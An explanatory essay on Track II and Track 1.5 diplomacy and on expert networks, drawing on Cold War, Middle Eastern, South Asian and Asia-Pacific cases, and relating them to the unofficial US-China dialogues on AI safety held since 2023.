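# Track II Diplomacy and Expert Networks as Routes to Influence on AI Governance

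## What unofficial diplomacy and expert networks are

Track II diplomacy is unofficial dialogue between people from rival countries or groups who speak only for themselves. Academics, retired officials, former officers, scientists and staff of non-governmental organisations meet in private, often over many years, to work on problems that their governments cannot or will not discuss openly. Transnational expert networks are looser groups of specialists from different countries who share a view of a problem and press it on several governments at once. Both give people who don't represent a government a way to influence international policy. Since 2023, people who worry about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to use it, especially between the United States and China.

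A Cold War example shows both the appeal of unofficial talks and the difficulty of measuring their influence. In 1984 the East-West Institute, a private organisation in New York, hosted what it describes as the first military-to-military talks between NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. Two years later the governments concluded the Stockholm Agreement, which committed each side to give notice of troop movements and accept inspections. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012), a master's project at the University of Victoria, repeats the institute's view that its talks helped lead to the agreement. That may be true, but the claim comes from the host, official negotiators wrote the agreement, and the order of events alone cannot show how much the private talks contributed.

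### The tracks

Track I is official diplomacy between governments, and Track II is unofficial attempts to resolve differences. Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, proposed these terms in a 1981 article in *Foreign Policy*. He defined Track II as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that aims to develop strategies, shape public opinion and organize people and resources to help end the conflict. The practice is older than the name. The Pugwash Conferences had gathered scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957, and the former Australian diplomat John Burton ran his first workshop in the mid-1960s. Montville was writing for other diplomats. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (Jones, 2015) recounts that many American diplomats thought unofficial dialogues were irrelevant at best, and some thought they were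 a nuisance.

Jones, who teaches at the University of Ottawa, defines Track II more plainly in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy*, a 2015 essay in the magazine Global Brief. He describes it as bringing together influential people from different sides of a conflict, unofficially, to discuss the issues and jointly develop ideas for managing or resolving it. This is narrower than Montville's definition, which admits any member of an adversarial group, because Jones wants participants whose views will count at home. It is also more modest, because it includes helping the parties manage a conflict better without resolving it, so a dialogue can be useful even if the rivalry outlasts it.

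The usual format is the problem-solving workshop, a small, private meeting in which members of opposed sides analyse a dispute together instead of bargaining over it. An impartial outsider, the "third party", often runs the discussion. Participants step back from their governments' positions and look for the causes of the dispute before considering possible remedies. Jones adds that the workshops form a continuing process and a single meeting is not enough.

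He also thinks it was probably a mistake to put "diplomacy" in the name, because the participants do not represent a state and should not try to. Governments have long disliked any confusion between private participants and official representatives. The US Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799, after a private citizen had gone to Paris on his own initiative to discuss relations with France. Under the act, unauthorised dealings with a foreign government over its disputes with the United States are punishable by a fine or up to three years in prison. George Shultz recalls in his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that, as secretary of state nearly two centuries later, he more than once had his department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a particular initiative. After leaving office, he came to view unofficial diplomacy more favourably.

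Track 1.5 falls between the two. In a primer for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Jennifer Staats and two colleagues describe it as dialogue between outside experts and government officials who attend in an unofficial capacity. Officials can try out an idea before it enters the policy process, and can keep talking if the official channel breaks down. But leaving officials out may make the conversation more open.

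In practice, the line between Track 1.5 and Track II is hard to draw. USIP excludes officials from Track II altogether, while Jones finds that some processes under that name include officials "acting in their private capacity". Fraser adds the case of a private participant who arrives with something close to instructions from a government. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than their American counterparts, and note that Soviet scientists at Pugwash were closer to their state than the Americans were to theirs. The same meeting can therefore be Track II for one delegation and nearly Track 1.5 for the other. The capacity in which participants speak is a more workable test than who employs them.

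People find it easier to speak in a personal capacity when their remarks won't be published under their names. The Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank, is meant to give them that assurance. It dates formally from 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule* by Resources for the Future (RFF). Under the wording Chatham House publishes, participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. When an event needs stricter confidentiality, Chatham House holds it off the record. The Rule is currently used in discussions of AI, including a Forum for Cooperation on AI dialogue on 23 July 2026, for which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was the briefing guide.

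Guest and colleagues think anonymity not only encourages candour but also keeps a sensible proposal from becoming controversial because of who first made it. They concede that it also weakens accountability. Anonymity also makes it harder for researchers to trace an idea from a meeting to a ministry, because they don't know who first proposed it.

### What a dialogue is for

Jones warns that "Track Two" has become a catch-all for very different activities, and that its critics are often objecting to the wrong kind of dialogue being used at the wrong moment. The clearest way to sort these activities is by purpose.

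Some dialogues try to reconcile communities by bringing together civic leaders or ordinary members of groups that have fought each other. They aim to influence society at large. Their organisers often want to change the conditions that keep a conflict going, including who holds power, and may rely more on public pressure than on private advice.

Other dialogues explore the terms of a settlement and involve people close to the leadership on each side. The Oslo process between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began this way and later became official. Influential Israelis and Palestinians had already met in Track II settings when Israeli law forbade such contact. In South Africa, people with links to the apartheid government met people with links to the banned African National Congress. Each side could find out whether it had a negotiating partner, and roughly where a compromise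 might lie, without conceding anything in public. Princeton University researchers writing about American interests in the Middle East similarly valued Track II as a source of ideas and a way to test proposals, but they warned policymakers that taking part carries risks.

Other unofficial diplomacy consists of long-running expert talks on regional security or a dangerous technology. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye of the research organisation RAND examined such talks in the Middle East and South Asia. She counted about 750 participants, some 200 of them military, at roughly 100 Middle East dialogue events during the 1990s. She concluded that the talks rarely produced dramatic shifts in policy, but that they taught an influential group to think in terms of cooperation, in regions where few people had previously known the basic concepts of arms control. After a 2018 report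 on nuclear weapons and cyber threats, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set up a similar dialogue between American and Russian specialists in nuclear policy and cybersecurity. NTI's *Risky Business* describes the dialogue as an effort to generate recommendations for reducing the risk.

AI safety dialogues belong with these expert talks, which affects how far the standard advice applies to them. Guest and colleagues drew mostly on two practitioners' handbooks, Jones's book and a 2010 volume by Burgess and Burgess, and observed that both are mainly about resolving violent conflict, particularly between sub-state groups. Jones treats regional security as a separate model. The evidence has a similar focus. USIP's *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of research on whether dialogue works, limits its recommendations to intractable conflicts over group identity.

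The word "conflict" in Montville's definition can be read broadly. Guest and colleagues take it to include groups that merely see their interests as incompatible, which certainly covers Washington and Beijing. The advice on listening, impartiality and repeated contact probably still applies, but the advice on working through a shared history of violence, or on judging when the parties are ready to settle, applies less well. Two machine-learning researchers from rival countries may have no quarrel with each other. Their difficulty is more likely to be uncertainty about the technology and distrust between their governments.

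AI safety organisers turned to this literature in 2023 partly because they had little else. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had spread concern about catastrophic risks, and several proposed remedies, such as treaties or a global regulator, would need cooperation between states. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, were on very poor terms. Guest and colleagues found hardly any work on AI safety dialogues, so they combined writing on Track II with studies of comparable past meetings and their own experience of AI governance. Their report appeared on 31 October 2023, less than two weeks after the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. That meeting took place at Ditchley Park in England on 18–20 October, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Fynn Heide, one of the report's three authors, had helped to develop the meeting, according to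 *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* by FAR.AI, the organisation that first housed the project. The borrowed advice did not cover capability diffusion, the unintended spread of knowledge about how to build more powerful AI systems. Guest and colleagues warned of this danger, which organisers of reconciliation workshops do not have to consider.

### Expert communities and advocacy networks

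Writers on AI governance often mention Track II together with two related ideas about how people outside government act across borders. One is the epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for valid knowledge, and a policy aim. Its members gain influence because governments facing a technical problem need someone to explain it.

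A transnational advocacy network consists of activists and organisations in several countries who campaign together for a shared principle. Expertise helps such a network, but commitment to the principle unites its members.

| | Membership | Method | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track II dialogue | Selected people from rival countries or groups, who may disagree about a great deal | Private, repeated discussion, often with a third party | Officials and opinion-formers in each participant's own country |
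| Epistemic community | Recognised experts who already share a diagnosis and a policy aim | Research, technical advice and posts inside official bodies | Policymakers who are uncertain about a technical problem |
| Transnational advocacy network | Activists and organisations with a common principle | Publicity, campaigning and political pressure | Governments, companies and international bodies, often through public opinion |

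The categories overlap in practice. A scientist can attend a confidential dialogue, advise a ministry and sign an open letter in the same year. Dialogues can also create expert communities. In *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, a paper for the Clingendael institute, Kaye describes hundreds of unofficial dialogues across the Middle East and South Asia as producing "nascent" policy communities that cross national borders. Guest and colleagues hope dialogues will do the same in AI, because such communities seem to have helped with nuclear arms control. Still, an epistemic community begins with agreement and looks for a government that will listen, while a Track II group usually has to reach agreement first.

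### From a meeting to a government's decision

For a dialogue to change what a government does, organisers have to select suitable people, who then have to build enough trust to think aloud together and produce something jointly. This may be a draft agreement, a consensus statement (a public text that the participants endorse) or only a common vocabulary. Ideas, people or relationships then have to move from the dialogue into official policy or wider society, a step known as transfer. Finally, officials have to act. Kaye divides the process into three broader stages, which are socialisation of a small elite, "filtering" to a wider public and adjustment of policy. She cautions that real dialogues do not always go through the stages in order.

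Any of these links can fail even when the others don't. Kaye found participants who opposed cooperation on principle, and others who were open-minded but had no influence at home. Contact sometimes worsened people's opinion of the adversary. But warm feelings may not be essential, since she also found that participants could come to value cooperation while still disliking the other side. A group that gets on well can still produce nothing new if its discussions turn into what Jones calls an exchange of official positions.

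Getting ideas beyond the dialogues was often the weak point. In the Middle East, cooperative ideas mostly stayed among the people who had attended, because defending them at home was dangerous. In South Asia, Kaye found no established way to pass ideas to officials, only informal and ad hoc contacts. A USIP publication recommends planning for this step, with confidential briefings and memos for officials and speeches or articles for the public. Even ideas that reach officials may remain well short of policy, as did one Gulf group's proposal for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which got further than most by reaching official deliberations in the Gulf Cooperation Council and the Arab League.

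Sometimes an idea appears to move from unofficial talks into official policy. India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, an idea that participants in Track II forums had discussed earlier. The contribution of unofficial talks is usually harder to establish, as with the nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in 2015. Some of the people involved in the official negotiations had met in unofficial ones. Jones, a practitioner with an interest in the answer, says that the dialogues probably did not cause the deal but "most certainly" helped to set the stage. Others can check that some of the same people took part in both, but assessing how much this mattered requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

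Kaye's regional comparison adds a reason for caution about such judgements. Unofficial ideas spread more easily when official relations are improving and stall when tension is high, so dialogue is hardest to arrange when governments most need it. If better relations encourage both dialogue and policy change, the two will occur together even where neither caused the other.

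## Who convenes, who pays and who takes part

The organiser of an unofficial dialogue has to choose a sponsor, a source of money, a moderator and guests. These choices affect whether each side trusts the meeting, how freely people speak and whether anyone in government takes notice afterwards.

### The sponsor and the funder

The sponsor, often a university, is the institution that lends its name to the invitation. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, began bringing Israelis and Arabs together in 1971. By October 1993 he had held about three dozen meetings, roughly two-thirds of them in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in affiliation with Harvard's Center for International Affairs (Hackney, *Prof Assists Mideast Peace*, 1993).

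In *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, Kelman and Cohen (1976) recommended academic sponsorship to counteract the norms of a conflict. People at a seminar expect to examine claims, including their own, whereas in a political confrontation they expect one another to defend their own side. An academic invitation probably also makes it easier for participants to explain at home why they went.

Governments sponsor dialogues too. Norway sponsored the meetings between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) that became the Oslo process (Çuhadar and Dayton, *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, 2012). Fraser says Norway and Switzerland have found a niche in this work through partnerships with non-governmental organisations, and recommends that Canada do the same to recover some of its lost influence. A sponsor with no stake in a dispute can therefore still want credit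 for helping to end it.

The funder may be separate from the convener and have its own demands. Fraser warns that it is hard to persuade a government to fund unofficial diplomacy if it expects measurable results from its grants. A donor whom one side distrusts can also discredit a meeting, as Pugwash's organisers learned during the Cold War. In a RAND study, Kaye found that some of the most prominent groups in the Middle East could not have survived without money from the US government or other, mostly Western, outsiders. Yet association with Western agendas helped domestic opponents attack cooperation with an adversary. Kaye concluded that new ideas about security gain more support when people in the region think the ideas serve the region's own interests and don't see them as a favour to outsiders.

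One compromise is to pair a local convener with a foreign donor. *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Ball and Kwa, 2010) reprints an article by the political scientist Herman Kraft that describes one example. In 1990 the Indonesian ambassador Hasjim Djalal organised informal workshops on the South China Sea, with support from his foreign ministry and Canada's aid agency. Countries with rival claims could discuss problems in the area without having to settle who had jurisdiction.

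### The facilitator

Fraser's summary of the classic workshop calls for a "neutral" third party to run the discussion. Practitioners often prefer the facilitator to be impartial but not neutral. An impartial facilitator gives both sides the same hearing and does not judge which is right, but is not neutral about how the meeting goes. He or she wants the participants to find a peaceful way forward, and steps in when someone starts lecturing or the two sides begin trading accusations, because otherwise the most forceful speaker could take over.

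In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Jones lists conditions that a problem-solving workshop is supposed to create. Participants should be equals in the room, even if their sides are not. They should have a common purpose, need one another's cooperation, and accept rules that let the facilitator steer them towards analysis. According to Kelman and Cohen, the facilitator can do this by offering a theory that helps to explain the dispute, commenting on what people have said, or pointing out what is happening between them. For example, if two delegations have spent an hour competing over who has suffered more, the facilitator might ask whether their governments do the same.

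Jones reports that no agreed standards exist for training facilitators. Most learn through study and a long apprenticeship, and practitioners disagree about whether the work depends on personal talent or should become a regulated profession. This matters because a facilitator who also chooses the guests, sets the agenda and writes the summary can favour one side without saying anything biased in the meeting.

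### Whom to invite

The right level of seniority depends on the purpose. Çuhadar and Dayton sort participants into political leaders who meet unofficially, influential people without office (such as newspaper editors and academics), and ordinary members of society (such as students). In their list of 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004, those for elites tended to seek ideas that negotiators could use, while most of those for ordinary people tried to build relationships.

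Kelman preferred workshop participants who were politically influential but held no office. An official's tentative remark can sound like a concession, so officials tend to keep to their instructions. People with no political connections can speak freely, but leaders have little reason to listen to them. Someone who advises leaders but doesn't speak for them can explore an idea without committing anyone, then take it to the decision-makers. *Interactive Problem Solving* (Kelman, 1998) describes the workshop as a place for "direct, noncommittal communication" whose results should eventually enter political debate and decision-making in both communities.

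He applied the preference flexibly. A typical workshop had four Israelis and four Palestinians, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Lauds Workshops on Mid East Tensions* (1990), and the participants included people from government and the PLO. The Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman* reports that many people credit him with helping to plant the seeds of the Oslo agreement. But the center is his own institution, and the Oslo talks were a separate channel with a different sponsor.

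Participants can also lose their access. According to Fraser, the organisers of the Dartmouth Conferences, a series of US–Soviet meetings that began in 1960, chose participants partly for their credibility with the administration of the day. An election could end that credibility. Worsening relations can have a similar effect. In Çuhadar and Dayton's data, the number of Israeli–Palestinian projects that sought political outcomes fell from 28 in the interim period of the Oslo process to 9 after the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. The number devoted to relationships stayed at 14, and grassroots meetings gradually replaced those between senior people.

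People who already favour cooperation are the easiest to recruit. They may reach agreement quickly, but that is little evidence of whether their governments or fellow citizens would accept it. They may also have little influence at home. Kaye advises organisers to consider a wide range of people, including some who are hostile at first, because a few may later hold important posts. One prominent Pakistani general attended several dialogues, published a book in favour of cooperative security, and by 2007 was his country's ambassador in Washington. An organiser might therefore invite people before they have power, though his career doesn't establish that the meetings changed his views or that he changed policy.

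Experienced insiders can be as unproductive as enthusiasts with no power. A former Pakistani foreign secretary, reviewing Jones's book for the newspaper Dawn, described a common complaint about Pakistan's unofficial meetings with India and Afghanistan, which was that retired officials, journalists and politicians merely repeated the official discussions and achieved as little. He had attended such meetings and thought the complaint partly fair, but maintained that some of their ideas had entered official thinking. Former officials know how government works, but some keep defending the views they held in office.

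A balanced dialogue needs participants with similar access to their governments, as well as equal numbers on each side. If one delegation can brief a minister while the other can only publish an article, the group's ideas may reach only one government. Çuhadar and Dayton note that earlier researchers identified asymmetry between Israelis and Palestinians as a barrier to carrying ideas into official talks. US–China meetings on AI may have a milder version of this problem, since Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to be closer to their government. Organisers can at least try to match participants by their role and access at home.

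Finally, organisers must decide how many participants to replace between meetings. If most people return, the group doesn't have to start again each time. Fraser cites the view that continuity allowed the Dartmouth participants to probe more deeply. But the members of a fixed group grow older, lose their contacts and may come to think alike. Kraft noted that organisers in Southeast Asia regularly invited the same people to different meetings and left others out, and that some of the region's institutes could not attract young scholars to succeed the regular participants.

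Staggered terms are a partial solution. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), which a group of policy institutes founded in 1993, gave its first two co-chairs terms of three and two years so that they would not leave at the same time.

### ASEAN-ISIS, CSCAP and the autonomy dilemma

CSCAP grew out of a network that policy institutes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) formed in 1984, the ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies (ASEAN-ISIS). By 2000 the network had members in eight countries, and Kraft considered it largely synonymous with Track II in Southeast Asia.

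Asian organisers used the term "Track II" loosely. Their meetings brought together think-tank experts, diplomats, military officers and politicians, all attending in an unofficial capacity (Rüland 2002). Elsewhere, such meetings would count as Track 1.5. Kraft repeats another scholar's description of the officials' private capacity as a "polite fiction".

These meetings multiplied as the Cold War ended. In 1989 there were only three or four multilateral channels for discussing security across the Pacific. By 1993–94 unofficial meetings took place more than once a week. In 1991 ASEAN-ISIS proposed that ASEAN's foreign ministers discuss regional security in their existing annual talks with outside partners. Two years later governments created the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), which *Multilateralism and Regional Security* (Naidu, 2000) describes as the first security institution designed just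 for the region. Its original aim was constructive dialogue among its members.

Kraft calls the network's recommendation "a factor" in the forum's creation, which seems about right. Naidu traces the forum to political uncertainty after the Cold War, and that uncertainty gave governments their own reasons to act. The institutes also gained regular access to ministers, with their representatives consulting ASEAN's foreign ministers every year from 1993.

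The founders of CSCAP wanted to extend this model across the Asia-Pacific. ASEAN-ISIS and institutes in Honolulu, Seoul and Tokyo had held preparatory meetings with participants from 17 countries. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist who later co-chaired the council, recalls that its founders wanted independence from official control so that members could discuss matters too sensitive for governments to raise. They also wanted officials to attend in a private capacity, because this would attract government resources and keep the proposals realistic. They thought an idea's chances of being put into practice should count as much as its merit.

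Each country in CSCAP has a committee with an institutional sponsor, such as a research centre at the Australian National University for Australia's and the foreign ministry for Russia's when those sponsors were in place. One co-chair comes from an ASEAN country and the other from outside ASEAN, and the outside post normally rotates among three regions. Committees from different countries also share responsibility for study groups. The Chinese, Indian and Japanese committees jointly chaired one on the growth of navies. This shared responsibility makes CSCAP less dependent on an outside facilitator than Kelman's workshops were.

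Officials listened to the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) because it was close to them. It submitted its first memorandum to the senior officials of the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) in April 1994, before the forum's first meeting. In 2001 the ARF adopted a working definition of preventive diplomacy and a set of principles for conducting it, both developed by a CSCAP group.

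More intrusive proposals did badly. The same group's work on a regional register of conventional arms stalled because most governments were content with the existing United Nations register and would not accept a more detailed one. Sheldon Simon's 2002 assessment of CSCAP, which Ball and Kwa also reprint, praised the council's achievements but found that its specialists tended to limit their ideas to what they thought governments would accept.

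In 2000, Kraft called this problem the "autonomy dilemma". The closer a dialogue is to governments, the better its access and the weaker its independence. Ties to officials gave the ASEAN-ISIS institutes privileged information and a chance to influence policy directly. But the need to preserve those ties discouraged criticism, especially as some of the newer members were government agencies.

In 1997, for example, Hun Sen led a coup in Cambodia just before the country was due to join ASEAN. Some members of ASEAN-ISIS drafted a statement criticising him, but others objected that it would violate ASEAN's principle of non-interference. The network never issued the statement, though the draft reached some foreign ministers privately.

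CSCAP's founders particularly wanted to draw China into regional discussions, and they thought an unofficial forum would be a safe place to deal with Taiwan. China agreed to take part only if the council never discussed Taiwan or cross-strait relations and Taiwan had no committee of its own. The other members accepted, and China joined in December 1996. Taiwanese participants first attended a working group two years later. In 2009 the Chinese committee presented terms for their attendance at the general conference, including a list of scholars approved in advance.

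A regional security council without China would have had little credibility, so the members had good reason to compromise. But the compromise meant they could no longer discuss one of the subjects for which the council's unofficial status should have been most useful.

Unofficial activities in the region also depended on governments and foundations for money. Governments supported activities that reinforced their policies, and could withdraw support when politics changed. Both governments and foundations cut back after the Asian financial crisis. In 1998 Jusuf Wanandi threatened to close Indonesia's Centre for Strategic and International Studies, a member of ASEAN-ISIS, because he felt it was losing political support.

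Kraft bases his argument on revealing episodes and interviews, and he does not count how many new ideas the institutes produced as they moved closer to governments. Some evidence contradicts a strict version of his argument. ASEAN-ISIS held an annual meeting on human rights from 1994, and in 1996 began to include a session on gender and security, though Kraft says such subjects remained marginal. The proposal that preceded the ARF was also a new idea, and it came from a well-connected network. In another chapter of Ball and Kwa's collection, Brendan Taylor and Anthony Milner argue instead that CSCAP later struggled to be heard because official forums had multiplied, partly through CSCAP's own earlier efforts, and had more money and influence.

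In a 2009 postscript, Kraft acknowledged that closeness to the ARF had benefits. ARF meetings featured some of CSCAP's reports prominently, and CSCAP's co-chairs were regularly invited. He noted that leaders who recognised the dilemma had responded by seeking still closer ties with the ARF, and concluded that Track II might just have to accept it.

### From two countries to many

In a dialogue between two countries, either side can end the talks by staying away. CSCAP had 21 member committees by 2009, and most of them could have left without ending it. China's absence would have mattered far more, so the others had a strong reason to accept terms from China that they could have refused from Papua New Guinea. A larger membership can therefore increase the influence of the most powerful participant.

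Balance is also harder to define. Kelman could invite four people from each side, but CSCAP's American committee had more than 200 members while the others averaged about 30 to 50. Rotating the chair gives smaller countries a formal share of control, but the committees remain unequal. Each committee also has its own members and sponsor, so no single convener can ensure that all participants are equally independent.

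Powerful countries may not want a large forum. Kaye found that India and Israel, the strongest states in the two regions she studied, preferred to deal with their neighbours one at a time. This preserved India's dominance. But a wider membership can help a dialogue survive when one relationship breaks down. As Arab–Israeli meetings became harder to hold and fund, Middle Eastern forums gave more attention to Iran and Gulf security.

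Kaye's comparison also bears on who should own the process. She judged that dialogue had gone further in South Asia than in the Middle East, and found that new South Asian policy centres had given it legitimacy and brought in more women and young people. Prominent groups in the Middle East still depended on outside money, although newer forums had begun to emerge from the Gulf itself. Local ownership probably helped in South Asia, but Kaye also points to a public more willing to support reconciliation, a stronger democratic tradition and normal diplomatic relations, and these influences cannot be separated using her two cases.

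Southeast Asian institutes had annual meetings with foreign ministers, while South Asian participants relied on informal contacts. Yet India and Pakistan adopted the missile-test notifications that unofficial groups had discussed, and Asia-Pacific governments rejected a detailed arms register. The two measures are not equivalent, but the outcomes suggest that reliable access to officials doesn't make them willing to accept a demanding proposal.

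### Access against distance

Kraft also describes activists and independent scholars in Asia who chose to keep their distance from governments. By the 1990s they were holding what he calls Track III meetings, which were openly critical of governments. Participants discussed the effects of economic globalisation, human rights in Burma and East Timor, and threats to people that discussions of state security tended to neglect. They could say what they thought, but few officials were able and willing to act on it. Many participants also distrusted Track II, fearing that their attendance at its meetings would only legitimise existing policy.

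The activists were free to criticise, but Kraft found that they often lacked expertise in security and could not agree on priorities. He suggested that Track II institutes, whose members officials already knew, cooperate with them and carry the activists' ideas to governments. The institutes would still decide which criticisms to pass on.

Kelman and Cohen recognised a related difficulty in 1976. A workshop is supposed to change its participants' thinking and to carry that change into policy, and these aims can place conflicting requirements on its design. The Asian experience suggests a version of this problem that researchers can test. They could compare dialogues on the same subject in the same period, and record how many members advise or have recently served a government, who sponsors the meetings and who pays. They could measure official attention by counting briefings for ministers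 and invitations to submit papers, and measure new ideas by checking each proposal against what the governments involved had already said in public. They would also need access to private drafts, because a well-connected group may save its boldest suggestions for officials, as the Cambodian episode showed.

If the autonomy dilemma is general, dialogues whose members are closer to officials will receive more official attention but produce fewer new ideas, so no single design can maximise both. Groups that repeatedly did best on both measures would count against it.

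## How repeated meetings build working trust

After an organiser has found a sponsor and chosen the participants, the participants still have to learn to speak frankly to the other side. Practitioners usually say that this takes trust, but they use the word for at least three things. Participants may come to like each other, become confident that the others will keep what they hear private, or learn to predict how the others will behave, including what they would accept or refuse.

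A counterpart may be likeable but indiscreet, or cold and suspicious but easy to predict. Kelman, in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, distinguishes trust between individuals from "working trust", a pragmatic belief that the other side has its own interest in achieving and keeping peace. An Israeli can have working trust in a Palestinian counterpart if he believes she has her own reasons to want a settlement, even if he doesn't believe she is fond of him. Working trust is therefore mainly a form of prediction, and it can grow even in a dialogue such as the Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI, whose organisers claim to rely on interest rather than trust.

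### Inside a problem-solving workshop

Burton designed his first workshop, while a professor at University College London, to settle a boundary conflict between Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. Fraser credits him with a new format, which Burton called "controlled communication" and which became the model for later workshops. Rouhana explains in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that in Burton's model, the leaders on each side pick the participants, who look for a solution and take it back to the leaders. Scholars still disagree about how much the first meetings affected the outcome.

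Kelman, who met Burton in the 1960s, had the smaller aim of helping Israelis and Palestinians understand each other's political needs and the constraints on each other's leaders. *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* (Demirdöğen, 2011) describes workshops that usually lasted about two and a half days, over a long weekend. The organisers briefed each side separately beforehand, which gave participants some reason to trust the organisers but little reason to trust one another.

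A workshop begins with ground rules. Saunders, Diamond and colleagues list the common ones in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*: participants listen without interrupting, keep to time limits, answer questions directly and try to see the problem as the other side sees it. They usually also agree not to quote anyone outside the room, and not to speak publicly about the substance of the discussions unless everyone consents. Participants find out whether the others kept this promise only after they have gone home, so a single workshop can't test their discretion.

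Each side then explains what it needs from a settlement and what it fears. Kelman put this step before any discussion of solutions because he thought needs for identity, security and recognition often drove conflicts, and the parties cannot divide those needs as they might land or money. In the Israeli–Palestinian workshop data behind *Disarming identities*, even the possibility of resolving the conflict seemed to make people fear annihilation.

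Hearing such fears can correct a common mistake. Demirdöğen explains that people tend to attribute an enemy's hostile acts to its character and its conciliatory acts to circumstances, so nothing the enemy does improves its image. A participant who learns what threat the other side thought it faced can begin to see the circumstances behind its hostile acts too. This may produce some sympathy, and it also makes the other side easier to predict.

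Next, the participants analyse together how the conflict works, and much depends on the facilitator's questions. Peter Jones facilitated some of the talks held around the US–Iran nuclear negotiations, in which Iranians kept saying that Americans did not respect Iran while the Americans concentrated on uranium enrichment. Jones asked the Iranians what they meant by "respect". *Viewing Conflicts as Problems to Be Solved Can Help Diplomacy* (Corinaldesi and Thakkar, 2021) reports that the resulting conversation lasted a day. The Iranians felt that the United States had never accepted the Islamic revolution and never would. An American who understood this could better judge how Tehran might receive an offer that dealt only with enrichment, even if he thought the complaint was unfair.

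Participants then suggest arrangements that might meet the needs of both sides. Nobody in the room can commit a government, so a suggestion carries little risk, and the reaction to it shows what the other side might accept. The reactions don't always divide by nationality. In September 1991 the American organisation Search for Common Ground brought Arabs, Israelis, Turks and Iranians together in Rome. When some of them proposed a joint campaign against torture, a retired Egyptian general and an Israeli general both objected that the region's governments would turn against everything else the group did. A Kuwaiti whom Iraqi captors had recently tortured replied that he had no interest in a group that couldn't oppose torture, and the generals gave way. Participants said later that they had never before seen Israelis and Arabs arguing on both sides of an issue.

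The group also discusses what would prevent leaders at home from adopting its ideas. In one of Kelman's workshops in the early 1980s, this discussion changed what the participants thought of each other. By the second day, each side believed that the other sincerely wanted a negotiated settlement. The organisers then summarised each side's stated needs, and wrote that the Palestinians needed to choose their own leaders. The Palestinians objected that the summary did not mention the PLO. The next day they said that reaching agreement would be no problem with non-Zionist Israelis like the ones in the room. The Israelis answered that they were loyal Zionists and listed their credentials.

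Kelman, who tells the story in the chapter by Saunders and colleagues, thinks each side learned that it was talking to members of the other's political mainstream. This mattered because a sincere person with no following cannot deliver an agreement. The exchange may well have made the participants less comfortable, but it gave both sides better grounds for judging whether a settlement could win support.

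Participants tend to grow to like each other outside the formal sessions. In December 1991, Protestant and Catholic politicians from Northern Ireland spent two and a half days in Des Moines, Iowa, discussing a possible bill of rights, then stayed up talking into the early hours in a hotel hospitality suite. Joseph Montville, who helped arrange the meeting, considers this informal time essential to building trust. The late nights also helped one Protestant participant understand his opponents. He valued such meetings for the chance to learn "what the other fellow needs", which he said he could never do at home.

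It is hard to say how typical these examples are. Rouhana complained in 2000 that practitioners seldom described their workshops in enough detail for others to repeat them. Workshops with the same name could focus on healing psychological wounds, on personal relations or on the political dispute. He found only anecdotal evidence that workshops produced the learning their organisers intended.

### The five stages of sustained dialogue

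Until 1990 Kelman's workshops were separate events. He and Rouhana then brought the same group of influential Israelis and Palestinians together periodically for three years. Harold Saunders, who had worked on Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy after the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, built his method, sustained dialogue, around repeated meetings. A group commits to meeting regularly, typically for three to five days every few months, with no fixed end. It discusses both practical problems and the relationships that have made them hard to solve.

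Saunders did not think a dialogue always needed an outside facilitator. The Dartmouth Conference never had one. In 1986, the Kettering Foundation, an American organisation, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' American Studies Institute began a Sino-American dialogue that also never had one. Senior participants from each side jointly chaired both dialogues.

The method has five stages. The first four columns of the table follow Saunders and colleagues and Slim's *The Sustained Dialogue Process in Tajikistan* (2005). The last column is an inference from what people do at each stage, since neither source measures the three meanings of trust separately.

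| Stage | Name | What participants do | What marks the move onwards | Trust it mainly builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deciding to meet | Weigh the risks of talking to an adversary | A group agrees to meet | Confidence in the organisers |
| 2 | Mapping | Air grievances and list the main problems | The group agrees which problems to examine in depth | Confidence that others will keep a confidence, if nothing leaks |
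| 3 | Probing | Analyse a problem and the relationships behind it | The group decides that the situation should change, and in what direction | Ability to predict what the other side wants and fears |
| 4 | Designing scenarios | Identify obstacles, the steps to overcome them and who could take those steps | The group has a plan and judges that conditions allow it | Ability to predict what the other side can deliver |
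| 5 | Acting | Carry out ideas together or separately | Changed circumstances may send the group back to stage 2 or 3 | Evidence of whether people do what they said they would |

Liking has no separate row because it can develop at any stage. It is probably least common in stage 2, when the two sides may be unable to look each other in the eye and speak mainly to the moderator.

Slim, who helped to run Saunders's best-known dialogue, says that participants pass from stage 2 to stage 3 when they stop talking *to* each other and start talking *with* each other. A moderator can hear this change, but an outside researcher would need a transcript and an agreed way of coding it. The later transitions are easier to observe because the group makes a decision or writes something down.

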